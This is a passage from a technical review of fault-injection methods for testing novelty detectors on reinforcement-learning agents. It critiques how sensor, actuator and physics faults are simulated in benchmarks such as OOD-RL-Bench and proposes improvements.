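| Other readings in the record | Normal | Growing sideways speed and distance from the pad |

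In the online version, the fault also affects readings from working sensors. A detector that only checks for unusual positions and speeds could therefore catch it, but would miss the same fault in the post-hoc record.

The post-hoc record is also flawed because it shows the side engine firing at a tilt of zero, which the policy would not have chosen from those readings. If the policy is deterministic and uses only the current observation, a program could run it on each recorded observation and compare its choice with the recorded action. This check would catch many post-hoc faults but no real sensor failures, because a real agent's actions always fit the readings it received. Detectors that use both states and actions may get some of their score from the same mismatch.

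Actuator and physics faults cannot be added to an existing recording. If a program replaced every action after step 166 with "left engine", the recording would still show the craft braking with its main engine and settling on the pad. Correcting the positions would require simulating where the left engine would have sent the craft. The policy would then respond to each new position with a different command, so the correction would amount to rerunning the episode with the fault in place. The same problem arises with heavier gravity, because the policy would have fired the main engine more often as the craft fell faster. Mittag and colleagues therefore inject these faults online.

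OOD-RL-Bench argues that injecting observation faults post hoc is faithful as long as the fault can be represented as a change to the recorded observations. This is true if only the monitor's copy is corrupted, for example when a radio link to the monitoring computer drops out while the agent's own readings stay correct. It is not true if the agent itself relies on the failing sensor. When Danesh and Fern passed corrupted readings to the policy, their LunarLander agent's average reward fell from 213.5 in normal episodes to 124.4 after a sensor shutdown, although they never corrupted more than a fifth of the readings. In OOD-RL-Bench, the lander flies exactly as before even under sensor dropout at full severity, because the fault is added only to the recorded observations.

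The advantage of post-hoc injection over online injection is that the clean and perturbed records differ only in the corrupted readings, so any change in a detector's score must come from the corruption. Mittag and colleagues also value post-hoc injection because every detector scores an identical trajectory, but online injection allows this too if experimenters record the run once and give the recording to every detector.

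Mittag and colleagues' sensor-fault results are therefore best read as applying to a corrupted monitoring feed. On four of the five post-hoc injectors, the best detector scores 0.997 or more. Online versions could be easier to detect, because the craft goes off course, or harder, because the mismatch between readings and actions disappears. The size of the difference is unknown because they do not apply the same sensor fault both ways. A new benchmark should inject sensor faults online by default and keep the post-hoc version as a separate test of faults in the monitoring feed.

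### Commanded and executed actions

When an actuator sticks, the environment no longer executes the action that the policy commands. Whether a detector can find the fault can depend on which of the two actions is recorded. PEDM detects a stuck actuator by comparing a command with its result, so it needs the command in the record. For example, the policy might command the main engine but the left engine fires. If the record contains only the executed action, PEDM correctly predicts the left engine's effect and misses the fault until the craft reaches unfamiliar states.

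Mittag and colleagues put the commanded action in the main record, where detectors use it, and store the executed action separately. This suits a robot that has access only to the commands sent to its motors. Many real machines also measure what their motors did, and on those machines, comparing the commanded and executed actions directly would reveal the fault without a trained detector. A benchmark should log both actions and state which one the detectors receive.

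Logging both the commanded and the executed action also lets experimenters count the steps on which the fault had any effect. An engine stuck on "off" changes nothing on steps where the policy commands "off", but the labels still mark those steps as abnormal.

Kernel density estimation was the best detector for the stuck actuator in OOD-RL-Bench, scoring 0.919 without using the commands sent to the engines. Mittag and colleagues caution that it detects the unusual places where the craft ends up, so the score is little evidence that it can diagnose the actuator itself.

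### Clean runs from the same seed

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Two LunarLander episodes with the same seed have the same terrain and the same initial push. For every online fault, Mittag and colleagues also run the episode from the same seed without the fault, so they can compare the two runs at matching times.

The two runs should be identical until the fault begins. If they are not, the injector may be drawing from the environment's random number generator and changing later events. Giving the injector its own generator would prevent this. It also helps to run the online code with the fault switched off. In OOD-RL-Bench this reproduces the ordinary clean runs, so the added code does not disturb the environment.

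After the onset, the clean and faulty runs diverge. At step 300, for example, the clean lander may be standing on the pad while the faulty one is still in the air. A detector may then score the two differently because they are in different phases of the flight, even if it has not detected the fault itself. Mittag and colleagues accept this and count such consequences as part of the fault. The clean run can also serve as the recording for a post-hoc version of the same sensor fault, so testing both ways takes little extra work.

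### Environments with randomness

Chobanov criticised the benchmark suites by Danesh and Fern and by Haider and colleagues for using only deterministic environments without noise. In such an environment, the same state and action always lead to the same next state, so even a small prediction error can reveal a fault. When normal outcomes vary, the detector has to distinguish a fault from normal random variation.

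Chobanov tested this in a ten-by-ten grid where the agent sometimes moves in the opposite direction to the one it chose. The agent also has a 10 per cent chance of observing a neighbouring square instead of its own. The fault rotates every movement by 90 degrees, so "up" moves the agent left. The detector hides parts of a short stretch of trajectory, reconstructs them and looks for unusual reconstruction errors.

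| Chance of moving the wrong way | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for perturbed trajectories | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

At 40 per cent, the agent gains only 0.2 squares per move on average, compared with 0.8 at 10 per cent. It mostly moves back and forth around one spot, with or without the fault. The dip at 20 per cent does not fit the trend, and Chobanov suspects a problem with the training or the data. Checking this would require repeated training runs, since each setting had only one trained detector.

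The detector correctly recognised 99 per cent of normal trajectories, but it misses changes in how random the environment is. If the chance of a wrong move rises from 10 to 30 per cent, every move is still one that could have happened before. To notice the change, a detector would have to track how often wrong moves occur over many steps. A benchmark with only deterministic environments cannot test whether a detector notices such changes.

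### What to record

Mittag and colleagues ask researchers to report the number of nominal and perturbed trajectories, the episode length, the onset, the detector settings, the random seeds, the saved policy, the environment and software versions, and how each confidence interval was computed. They also ask researchers to state whether the injection was post-hoc or online for each result. Their own code saves most of this automatically with every run.

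It is also worth storing the true state, the observations that the policy and the detector each received, and the commanded and executed actions at each time step. The two observations differ under post-hoc injection, so storing both shows which kind of sensor fault the benchmark tested.

Experimenters should publish the trajectories as well as the seeds. A different processor or software version can change a calculation slightly, which may be enough to change the policy's action and alter the rest of the episode. The files are small, at about 1.6 megabytes for 20 LunarLander episodes of 500 steps with 20 numbers per step.

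## Injecting sensor faults

Sensors on working robots wear out, and Peri, Pandit and colleagues, in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, describe sensor failure as common. Robust-Gymnasium's *Observation Disruptor*, part of a suite for testing how well agents withstand disturbances, has the general form of an online sensor fault:

s̃ₜ = D(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the true state, D is the fault and s̃ₜ is what the policy receives. Delayed and frozen sensors need a slightly wider definition, because their output also depends on earlier states.

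### The injectors and their formulas

Most of the sensor injectors come from two suites. Danesh and Fern use independent noise, shutdown, wrong calibration and a drift that grows over time. Mittag and colleagues use independent noise, random dropout, delay, shuffling and the regime switch. Neither suite has a sensor that freezes at its last value. The main source for that fault is the Real-World RL suite. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes the suite, which was built to test how well agents learn under practical difficulties such as noise and delay.

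In the table, oₜ is the correct reading at step t, and õₜ is the injector's output from the onset t\* onward. v is the severity, from 0 to 1, and d is the reading's normal standard deviation.

| Injector | Output | Parameters | Fault it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | õₜ = oₜ + εₜ, with a fresh random εₜ at each step | Mean and standard deviation of εₜ; in OOD-RL-Bench, 0 and v × d | Inaccurate sensor |
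| Shutdown | õₜ = 0 | Which readings | Dead sensor |
| Wrong calibration | õₜ = c × oₜ | Factor c, from 1.25 to 10 | Miscalibrated sensor |
| Random dropout | õₜ = 0 with probability p, otherwise oₜ | p = 0.8v | Intermittent failure, lost data |
| Delay | õₜ = oₜ₋ₖ | k = 10v, rounded up | Slow communication or processing |
| Shuffling | õₜ = o at a randomly chosen other step after onset, using each step once | Share v of the readings | Software that mixes up readings |
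| Regime switch | õₜ = m + √(1 + 2v) × (oₜ − m) + 2v × d, where m is the average | v | Move to a new operating regime |
| Freeze | õₜ = the last reading before onset | Which readings, for how long | Stuck sensor |

### Noise and the scale of each reading

Danesh and Fern chose their settings separately for each environment. They alter at most 20 per cent of the readings and choose which ones at random for each episode. The third column below gives that limit as a whole number of readings.

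| Environment | Readings | 20% limit | Noise mean, standard deviation | Calibration factor | Normal reward | Reward with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | 1 | 2, 2 | 10 | −78.7 | −90.9 |
| CartPole | 4 | 0 | 1, 2 | 3 | 500 | 448.3 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 1 | 0, 1 | 3 | 213.5 | 185.8 |
| Ant | 28 | 5 | 0, 1 | 2 | 3297.2 | 2172.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 3 | 0, 0.12 | 1.25 | 2820.9 | 2100.6 |
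| Hopper | 15 | 3 | 0, 1 | 1.25 | 2678.0 | 1928.4 |
| Walker2D | 22 | 4 | 0, 0.12 | 1.25 | 2240.8 | 1665.3 |

The 20 per cent limit cannot hold literally for CartPole, which has four readings. The noise lowered the agent's reward, so it must have affected at least one reading, or 25 per cent of them.

CartPole's noise is also very large for some of its readings. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, an episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees (about 0.21 radians) or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Danesh and Fern give no units for their noise. If it applies to the raw readings, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 is large but tolerable for the cart's position. For the pole's angle, the mean alone is nearly five times the failure limit. Even with the pole upright, about 93 per cent of the angle readings would be beyond that limit. About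 85 per cent would be outside the range of ±0.42 radians that the page lists for this reading, so a simple range check would catch the fault almost at once.

An agent with such an angle reading would probably drop the pole within a few steps, which is the kind of crash Danesh and Fern wanted to exclude. Their average reward of 448 does not rule out such crashes. An agent that failed immediately whenever the noise hit the angle, and never otherwise, would still average about 438 if the onset were equally likely at any of the 500 steps and the noise hit each of the four readings equally often. It would lose 250 steps on average in a quarter of the episodes. To check for early crashes, experimenters would need to report how long the agent survives after onset, separately for each affected reading.

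Scaling the noise to each reading avoids most of this. In OOD-RL-Bench, the noise at full severity has the same standard deviation as the reading in the clean episode. If the pole's angle had a standard deviation of 0.02 radians, so would the noise, which is a hundredth of Danesh and Fern's.

Scaling does not help with readings that can take only certain values. Two of LunarLander's eight readings are flags that are 1 when a leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise, and Mittag and colleagues add noise to all eight. In an episode where the craft lands, a flag might read 0.3 or −0.2, which never happens in normal running. A detector could score well just by checking for such values, although a real contact switch is more likely to stick at 0 or 1. It would be better to flip or freeze these flags and add noise only to continuous readings.

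Acrobot has a similar problem with calibration. Four of its six readings are sines and cosines of the joint angles. These cannot exceed 1, but a calibration factor of 10 turns a cosine of 0.8 into 8. Miscalibrating the angle first and then computing its sine and cosine would be more realistic, because the readings would be wrong but possible.

### Zeros, shuffles and regime switches

Shutdown and dropout both set readings to zero, but after a shutdown the reading stays there, while dropout makes it jump repeatedly between zero and its correct value. A detector that compares successive readings therefore gets new evidence of dropout at nearly every jump. At full severity, dropout in OOD-RL-Bench sets an average of 6.4 of LunarLander's eight readings to zero at each step. At a severity of 0.1, it selects at least one reading on about half of the steps.

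Some of these dropouts change nothing, because a leg flag is already zero while the craft is in the air. Those steps are still labeled abnormal, as with an engine stuck on "off".

Unlike a large fixed offset, wrong calibration barely changes a reading close to zero, but it is easier to detect when the pole is moving. If CartPole's angle sensor multiplies the angle by 3, a change of 0.01 appears as 0.03, while the angular velocity reading still corresponds to a change of 0.01. A model that predicts the next angle from the current angle and angular velocity will therefore be wrong even when both readings look ordinary.

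Shuffling in OOD-RL-Bench takes some of the readings and rearranges each one's values in time. Each reading keeps the same average and spread over the period after onset, but it no longer fits the readings around it. Mittag and colleagues compare this to sensor cross-talk or to software that confuses one signal with another. The comparison is loose, because shuffling keeps every value with its own sensor, while software that confused two signals might put the craft's height in the column for its tilt.

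Shuffling also uses readings from the future. The value recorded at step 170 may come from step 450, so no sensor could produce it and an online injector could not apply the shuffle. Swapping two readings from the onset onward would be closer to the fault that Mittag and colleagues describe, and it works online. It would probably also be harder to detect, since both signals would still change smoothly. Swapping readings with similar ranges, such as horizontal and vertical speed, would make the test more demanding.

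At full severity, the regime switch shifts every reading by two standard deviations and triples its variance. The injector changes position and speed separately, so the recorded speed no longer matches the change in position. This is closer to every sensor losing its calibration at once than to the new operating regime Mittag and colleagues describe, because a craft in a new regime would still obey the laws of motion. A detector's score on this fault is therefore weak evidence that it would notice an agent operating normally in an unfamiliar place.

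### Noise that becomes correlated over time

Nasvytis and colleagues argue that independent noise is a poor model of many real faults. A smudge on a robot's camera lens, for instance, causes similar errors in one reading after another. Their Autoregressive Noised Observation scenarios, or ARNO, imitate this with noise that depends on its own earlier values. Before the onset, the noise nₜ is a fresh random number εₜ at each step. Afterwards it follows one of two rules:

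first-order: nₜ = φ nₜ₋₁ + εₜ

second-order: nₜ = φ nₜ₋₂ + εₜ

The constant φ sets how strongly the noise depends on its past values, and Nasvytis and colleagues illustrate both rules with φ = 0.95. Under the first rule, each error is close to the previous one, so a reading that is too high tends to stay too high for a while. Under the second, each error is close to the one two steps earlier, so the even-numbered and odd-numbered steps form two separate series and neighbouring errors are unrelated. The program generates a separate noise series for every reading.

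Nasvytis and colleagues want the size of the noise to stay constant through the onset because they are testing whether detectors respond to a change in its structure. If the noise also grew, a detector could succeed by responding to larger errors, without any sensitivity to time.

Their printed formulas do not achieve this on their own. Under either rule, the variance of the noise eventually settles at

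Var(n) = Var(ε) / (1 − φ²)

With φ = 0.95, this is about 10 times the variance of independent noise, and the typical error is about 3.2 times as large. To keep the size constant, the program has to shrink the random part:

nₜ = φ nₜ₋₁ + √(1 − φ²) εₜ

For φ = 0.95, the multiplier is 0.31. The second-order rule needs the same correction.

The results suggest that Nasvytis and colleagues applied some such correction. In their simplest scenario, the observation is pure noise. The best forecast of independent noise is its average, so PEDM's errors should have grown sharply if the noise had tripled in size. Yet PEDM scored an AUROC of 0.51 on first-order noise and 0.50 on second-order noise, no better than guessing. Anyone who rebuilds the scenarios from the formulas should still measure the noise before and after onset, because a missing correction would make the test much easier.

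If the size of the noise stays constant, first-order and second-order noise affect a one-step predictor differently. Suppose the predictor adds the expected movement to the latest reading. Its error then includes the difference between two neighbouring noise values. For independent noise, the standard deviation of that difference is 1.41 times that of the noise. For first-order noise with φ = 0.95, it is only 0.32 times, so the readings become easier to predict after the fault begins, and a detector that looks only for large errors will treat them as more normal than before. For second-order noise, the figure stays at 1.41 because neighbouring values remain uncorrelated, so such a detector cannot detect the fault unless it also compares readings two steps apart.

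### Delayed readings

OOD-RL-Bench delays only the recorded observations. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues instead delay the observations the agent receives, by up to 20 steps, using a buffer between the simulator and the agent. The agent therefore acts on old information, and its performance falls as the delay grows. In CartPole, where a step lasts 0.02 seconds, a ten-step delay lasts 0.2 seconds. If the pole is turning at 0.5 radians per second, the delayed angle is wrong by 0.1 radians, nearly half the failure limit.

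The start of the delay needs some care. With a ten-step delay from step 166, the OOD-RL-Bench formula puts the reading from step 156 immediately after the one from step 165. The craft seems to jump back in time, which gives detectors a clue at the onset. On a real machine, a sudden delay would more likely cause a gap. The monitoring program has already received the reading from step 165, and the next one arrives ten steps late, so it would probably keep using the old value in the meantime. A more realistic formula is

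õₜ = o at step max(t\* − 1, t − k)

A benchmark can delay a sensor by holding its last reading for k steps and then reporting later readings with a constant delay. The onset looks like a short freeze, which a detector based on recent windows may catch. Experimenters should score the first k steps separately from the rest, since a detector might catch the freeze but miss the delay.

Once the delay is steady, the main clue is the mismatch between actions and readings, but this cannot show which component is at fault. If the sensor is five steps late, a push at step 200 affects the recorded observations five steps later than usual. The same happens if the sensor works and the motor responds five steps late. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that observation delays and action delays lowered their agents' performance by similar amounts. A detector that has only the commands and the delayed readings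 can raise an alarm in either case, but it needs other information, such as time stamps from the sensor, to tell an observation perturbation from a dynamics perturbation.

### Frozen readings

A frozen sensor is harder to notice than a sensor that drops to zero, because its last reading was correct and there is no jump at the onset. In CartPole, suppose the angle sensor freezes at 0.01 radians while the angular velocity sensor still works and reads 0.5 radians per second. The simulator computes the next angle as

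next angle = current angle + 0.02 × angular velocity

so the angle should change by 0.01 at every step. If the pole kept turning at this speed, the readings would be as follows.

| Steps since the freeze | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True angle | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Angle reading | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Angular velocity reading | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

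The pole reaches the failure limit after 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, while the sensor still shows it as almost upright. A useful detector has to detect the fault well before then.

| Detector | Response to the frozen angle |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on one observation | Little or none while the other readings stay within their normal range |
| Mahalanobis distance on two successive observations | Strong or negligible, depending on the constant λ |
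| PEDM, ACTI-Forward | A prediction error of 0.01 in the angle at each step |
| Ensemble disagreement, spread of Q-values | Little or none while the readings look familiar |
| DEXTER, DEEDEE | A change that builds up as identical values fill the ten-step window |

In the second row, whether the detector finds the fault can depend on λ, the small constant added to the covariance matrix. In nominal data, the next angle minus the current angle minus 0.02 times the velocity is always zero. The frozen sensor makes it −0.01. Because this combination never varies in nominal data, only λ limits how much the difference raises the score. On raw readings, the freeze adds about 0.00005/λ to the score, which is 50 if λ is one millionth but 0.05 if λ is one thousandth. Normal scores average at most 8, the number of readings in two observations, so the detector finds the fault with the smaller λ and misses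 it with the larger one.

PEDM can miss the frozen angle because its score adds up the squared errors of all the readings. The frozen angle contributes only 0.0001. If the model's predictions of the cart's speed are usually off by 0.05, they contribute 0.0025 and hide the fault, unless the program rescales the readings first. ACTI-Forward largely avoids this problem because it scales each error by its usual size.

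As the pole falls, prediction models also produce a second sign of the fault, an error in predicted angular velocity. The more the pole leans, the faster it accelerates. After ten steps the true angle is 0.11, but the model still calculates from 0.01. By CartPole's equations, its prediction of the next angular velocity is then off by about 0.03 radians per second, even though the angular velocity sensor works correctly.

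All of these clues depend on the pole moving. If its angular velocity were only 0.02 radians per second, the missing movement would be 0.0004 radians per step. A good policy keeps the pole nearly still for long periods, when a frozen sensor may do no harm. The window-based detectors have an advantage here, because a simulator that calculates to many decimal places rarely gives exactly the same reading twice, even when the pole is nearly still.

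That advantage may not carry over to real hardware. A sensor that rounds to the nearest 0.01 radians would often repeat readings during normal operation, so DEXTER and DEEDEE would rate a freeze as less unusual. A benchmark can test this by rounding the readings in both the nominal and the perturbed data. It should also include a simple rule that raises an alarm after, say, ten identical readings in a row. If the rule does as well as a trained detector, the test is too easy to justify training one.

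### Stuck and dropped sensors in the Real-World RL suite

The Real-World RL suite includes code to simulate sensors that freeze ("stuck" sensors) and sensors that drop to zero. For both faults, users can set the probability that each reading fails and the number of steps the failure lasts. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tried probabilities from 0 to 0.7 and durations of up to 50 steps.

These tests measure how well agents perform a task after training with the same faults present. The faults were not designed for novelty detection, and a stuck sensor is part of normal operation for an agent trained with one. In a related test, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues added up to 100 meaningless random readings to the observations, and the agents still learned to perform as well as before in three of four tasks. A detector fitted on such an agent's trajectories would probably not flag the disturbance, because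 those trajectories already include it.

To reuse the code in a novelty detection benchmark, experimenters would have to train the agent with the fault switched off, record nominal trajectories, and switch the fault on at a chosen step. They would also need different labels, because the usual rule is to label every step after the onset as abnormal, and these sensors fail and recover repeatedly. If every working sensor has a 1 per cent chance of failing at each step and stays stuck for 50 steps, each sensor is stuck about a third of the time. With the five readings of the suite's CartPole task, at least one would be stuck on about 87 per cent of steps. With the 18 readings of its walking task, that rises to more than 99 per cent, so labelling a step abnormal whenever any sensor is stuck would mark nearly every step. Logging each sensor's state separately would avoid this and let experimenters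 check whether a detector's score falls when a sensor recovers.

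## Changing the physics and the actuators

A sensor fault alters the data directly, but a dynamics perturbation is visible only in how things move. If the agent avoids the movements that the perturbation affects, even a large change to the setting leaves little to detect.

### Heavier gravity in CartPole

CartPole's simulator computes the pole's angular acceleration as

θ̈ = [g sin θ − cos θ (F + m l θ̇² sin θ) / M] / [l (4/3 − m cos² θ / M)]

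Here θ is the pole's angle from vertical, θ̇ its angular velocity, F the force on the cart, m the mass of the pole, M the combined mass of the cart and pole, and l half the pole's length. OCaml's *package fehu* lists constants that match Gymnasium's CartPole: g = 9.8, F = ±10, m = 0.1, M = 1.1, l = 0.5, and a time step of 0.02 seconds.

Gravity enters the formula for the pole's angular acceleration only through g sin θ in the numerator. If gravity rises from 9.8 to 11 m/s² while the pole leans by 0.05 radians, the numerator grows by 1.2 × 0.05, or 0.06. The denominator is 0.62, so the pole's angular acceleration increases by 0.10 rad/s², which adds 0.002 rad/s to its angular velocity over one step.

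| Lean (radians) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra angular acceleration (rad/s²) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Extra angular velocity per step (rad/s) | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

One push on the cart changes the pole's angular velocity by 0.29 rad/s, as much as the extra gravity adds in 150 steps at a lean of 0.05 radians. The policy can therefore cancel the extra gravity's effect with a slightly different mix of pushes, and the pole stays nearly upright, where gravity has the least effect. Better agents can make this fault harder to detect, because a policy that let the pole swing out to 0.20 radians would give a detector a signal about four times as large as one that kept it within 0.05 radians.

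Changes to other parameters are easier to detect. The next table shows the effect of doubling each parameter in turn. The second column assumes the pole is upright and not turning.

| Parameter doubled | Angular acceleration from one push (rad/s²) | Angular acceleration from gravity at a lean of 0.05 (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 0.79 |
| Gravity | 14.6 | 1.58 |
| Mass of the pole | 14.3 | 0.84 |
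| Mass of the cart | 7.4 | 0.76 |
| Length of the pole | 7.3 | 0.39 |
| Strength of the push | 29.3 | 0.79 |

Two injectors that both double a parameter can produce very different tests. In CartPole, doubling the pole's mass hardly matters, but doubling its length halves the effect of every push. Because the environment has no action that leaves the cart alone, every action reveals the change.

Changing a mass mid-episode can also introduce an error, because programs often compute the total mass M only once, at the start. If an injector changes only the pole's mass, the equation combines the new pole mass with the old total, which is physically inconsistent. Facebook's *Source code for mtenv.envs.control.cartpole*, a version of the task with variable physics, recalculates the total when it sets new masses.

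### Small ranges and large grids

Danesh and Fern use one injector to change gravity and another to change the agent's own components. The second changes lengths and masses in Acrobot and CartPole, engine power in LunarLander, and motor power in the simulated bodies.

| Environment | Gravity | Components | Reward lost, gravity | Reward lost, components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 10 to 11 | Length 0.5 to 2, mass 0.5 to 2 | 36% | 44% |
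| CartPole | 9 to 11 | Length 0 to 2, mass 0 to 1 | 19% | 18% |
| LunarLander | 9 to 10 | Main engine 10 to 15, side engines 0 to 1 | 53% | 62% |
| Ant | 9.8 to 10.5 | Power 1.5 | 41% | 38% |
| HalfCheetah | 9.8 to 10.5 | Power 0.6 | 28% | 31% |
| Hopper | 9.8 to 10.5 | Power 0.65 | 45% | 40% |
| Walker2D | 9.8 to 10.5 | Power 0.35 | 32% | 39% |

Most of the gravity ranges include the normal value of 9.8. If the program draws CartPole's gravity evenly between 9 and 11, a fifth of the episodes labelled abnormal have gravity within 0.2 of normal. A detector that does not flag these episodes loses points for missing a change of at most 2 per cent. Excluding values close to 9.8 would fix this.

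CartPole's length range includes zero, which makes the program divide by zero. With a half-length below about 0.014, a single push tips an upright pole past the failure limit within two steps. Lengths this short would rarely be drawn, but poles somewhat longer than these would also fall quickly under a policy trained on the normal length.

The lost rewards are hard to explain by such small changes in gravity. Hopper's gravity rises by at most 7 per cent, yet the agent loses 45 per cent of its reward. If the onset is equally likely at any step and reward normally builds up evenly, an agent that earned nothing after the onset would lose 50 per cent on average. Many of the hoppers probably fell soon after the change, although Danesh and Fern chose their settings to prevent that. CartPole's loss of 95 steps per episode is also surprising, because a push easily outweighs the extra gravity. Either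 these policies were fragile, or the code changed more than the listed settings suggest. Anyone replicating the work should check this, and may have to rebuild the injectors, because the introduction to *Anomalous RL Environments* describes only the four sensor faults.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro make far larger changes. For CartPole, they vary gravity, the two masses, the pole's length and the strength of the push. They divide and multiply each default by every whole number from 2 to 10, which gives 18 values per parameter and 90 altered versions in total. Pendulum has 40 altered versions, with gravity, mass, length, maximum speed and maximum torque each ranging from a twentieth of the default to 20 times the default.

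The smallest change in these grids is therefore a factor of two, while the largest change to CartPole's gravity in Danesh and Fern's suite is 12 per cent. These benchmarks don't test detectors on changes between those two sizes, where a usable alarm threshold would probably lie.

The most extreme settings in the grid change the task itself. In CartPole, a push can right the pole only while it outweighs gravity, which requires tan θ to be below F / (M g). With normal settings, this holds up to a lean of 0.75 radians, well past the failure angle that ends the episode. With ten times the gravity or a tenth of the push, it holds only up to 0.09 radians, less than half the failure angle. An agent may fail at these settings because no controller could balance the pole, rather than because of a gap in its training.

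Raising a parameter can also have a different effect from lowering it by the same factor. Pendulum caps the rod's speed at 8 radians per second. Under its equations, a rod that falls freely from upright passes the bottom at 7.7 radians per second, so the cap rarely matters in a normal swing-up. Raising the cap even to 160 should therefore change almost nothing, but halving it to 4 makes the swing-up from the bottom impossible. Raising the maximum torque may also have no effect if the policy never outputs more than the original limit.

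Because some settings are harmless, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro first run the trained agent on every version and test the detectors only on those where it fails. This fits a definition of novelty as something the agent cannot handle, but it leaves out the cases that would show whether a detector raises needless alarms. The test set also depends on the agent, so the detectors for an agent trained with dropout and for an ensemble may be tested on different faults.

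### Interfering with the actions

Danesh and Fern simulate wind by changing the agent's actions. In the three environments with a fixed list of actions, a wind from the left cancels a share of the pushes to the left and reinforces those to the right. The share is 66 per cent in Acrobot and CartPole and 50 per cent in LunarLander. For the four simulated bodies, they add a value to the action and list a setting of 33 per cent.

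This wind has no effect on a lander coasting with its engines off, whereas a real wind would push on the whole body whether or not the motors were running. It behaves more like a weak thruster on one side, and the scores are best interpreted that way. Gymnasium's LunarLander now has an optional wind that acts on the craft itself, which would be a better choice for a new benchmark.

The imitation wind shows that a well-hidden fault can still leave a trace in the policy's commands. If 66 per cent of CartPole's pushes to the left have no effect, the policy has to command "left" on about 75 per cent of steps, instead of 50 per cent, to keep the cart in place. The reinforced pushes to the right would raise this share further. If the policy manages this, the pole stays up and the readings look fairly normal, but most of the commands are now "left". No single command is unusual, so a detector has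 to track the commands over time. DEXTER and DEEDEE could do this if experimenters added the commands to the readings these detectors monitor.

Haider and colleagues separate faults in the agent's actions from faults in its body and surroundings. Nasvytis and colleagues reran five of the Haider group's injectors in CartPole and Reacher, each at a minor and a severe setting.

| Injector | Change | Possible real cause |
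|---|---|---|
| Action factor | Executed action = c × commanded action | Weak battery, worn motor |
| Action noise | Executed action = commanded action + random εₜ | Loose gears, electrical interference |
| Action offset | Executed action = commanded action + b | Badly centred actuator |
| Body mass factor | Mass = c × normal mass | Payload |
| Force vector | Constant outside force on the body | Wind, a dragging cable |

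In CartPole, some of these injectors overlap. The agent only chooses between two pushes, so an action factor has to change the strength of the push, as in Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's grid. An offset of +1 turns pushes of 10 and −10 into 11 and −9, which has the same effect as a steady outside force of 1 on the cart. Averaging scores over all five injectors would then count nearly the same fault twice.

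The labels "minor" and "severe" are not comparable across tasks. In Reacher, PEDM scored 0.64 on the minor change in body mass and 0.56 on the severe one, so the severe setting was no easier to detect. Reacher's arm also moves in a horizontal plane, so changing gravity would not affect its motion. A benchmark should publish the constants used in each setting and the reward the agent loses there.

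Robust Gymnasium's *Action Disruptor* has code for several of these faults that new suites can reuse. It adds Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a constant shift to the action, either at every step or at set intervals.

The stuck actuator perturbation in OOD-RL-Bench replaces the agent's commanded action with a held one. The severity sets the probability of this replacement at each step after the onset, so at full severity the agent has no control for the rest of the episode.

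The effect depends heavily on which action the injector holds. In LunarLander, a lander stuck on "main engine" may climb away, one stuck on a side engine spins, and one stuck on "no engine" drops. All three count as the same fault at the same severity. Averaging over them hides which ones a detector can find, so experimenters should report results for each held action separately.

This fault is also broader than its name suggests. LunarLander receives a single command that selects one engine or none, so holding that command removes control of every engine, much as a frozen flight computer would. To imitate a single broken thruster, an injector could change every "left engine" command to "no engine" and leave other commands unchanged. The agent could then still land in many cases, which would make the fault a more useful test of early warning.

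### Writing changes into the simulator's state

Some injectors leave gravity, masses and motors alone and overwrite the simulator's state. Nasvytis and colleagues do this in their Autoregressive Noised State scenarios, or ARNS, the dynamics counterpart of their correlated sensor noise:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ + nₜ, aₜ)

where f is the normal simulator and nₜ is the noise, which they scale to each reading's standard deviation. As in the sensor version, only the correlation of the noise changes at the onset.

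Because each new state starts from the disturbed one, the noise builds up. Without correction, first-order noise with φ = 0.95 would move a position about five times as far in 50 steps as independent noise of the same size, and second-order noise would move it about four times as far. The policy will correct much of this, but the agent may still reach states it rarely visited before. A detector can therefore succeed in ARNS by flagging unusual states, without responding to the correlation that the scenario is meant to test.

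The disturbance is also physically odd because it shifts the cart's position without giving it the velocity a real shove would. Correlated noise in the force on the cart would be more realistic, since the simulator would then compute the cart's motion from that force.

OOD-RL-Bench raises the same issue with its dynamics scaling. After each step, the injector takes the change in the state, multiplies it and writes the result back:

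sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + (1 + 1.5v) (f(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ)

At full severity (v = 1), every change is 2.5 times its normal size. The main results match the v = 0.8 row of a separate severity test, so they probably use that setting, which is a factor of 2.2. Mittag and colleagues say the injector simulates an abrupt change in effective mass, friction or actuator gain, such as a new payload or different terrain.

The equations of motion do not support that description. For a lander in flight, the physical changes would have these effects:

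| Change | Acceleration from gravity | Acceleration from the engines | Movement per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft 2.2 times heavier | Normal | 0.45 times normal | Velocity × time |
| Engines 2.2 times stronger | Normal | 2.2 times normal | Velocity × time |
| Gravity 2.2 times stronger | 2.2 times normal | Normal | Velocity × time |
| State changes multiplied by 2.2 | 2.2 times normal | 2.2 times normal | 2.2 × velocity × time |

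No change in mass, friction or engine power can make a craft travel 2.2 metres in a second while its velocity is 1 metre per second. The closest match to the last row is a longer time step. The simulator normally advances 50 times per second of flight, and the scaled version behaves roughly as though the agent could act only 23 times per second. An overloaded computer can cause this kind of fault by slowing down a control loop, but it is a different fault from a change in mass, friction or engine power.

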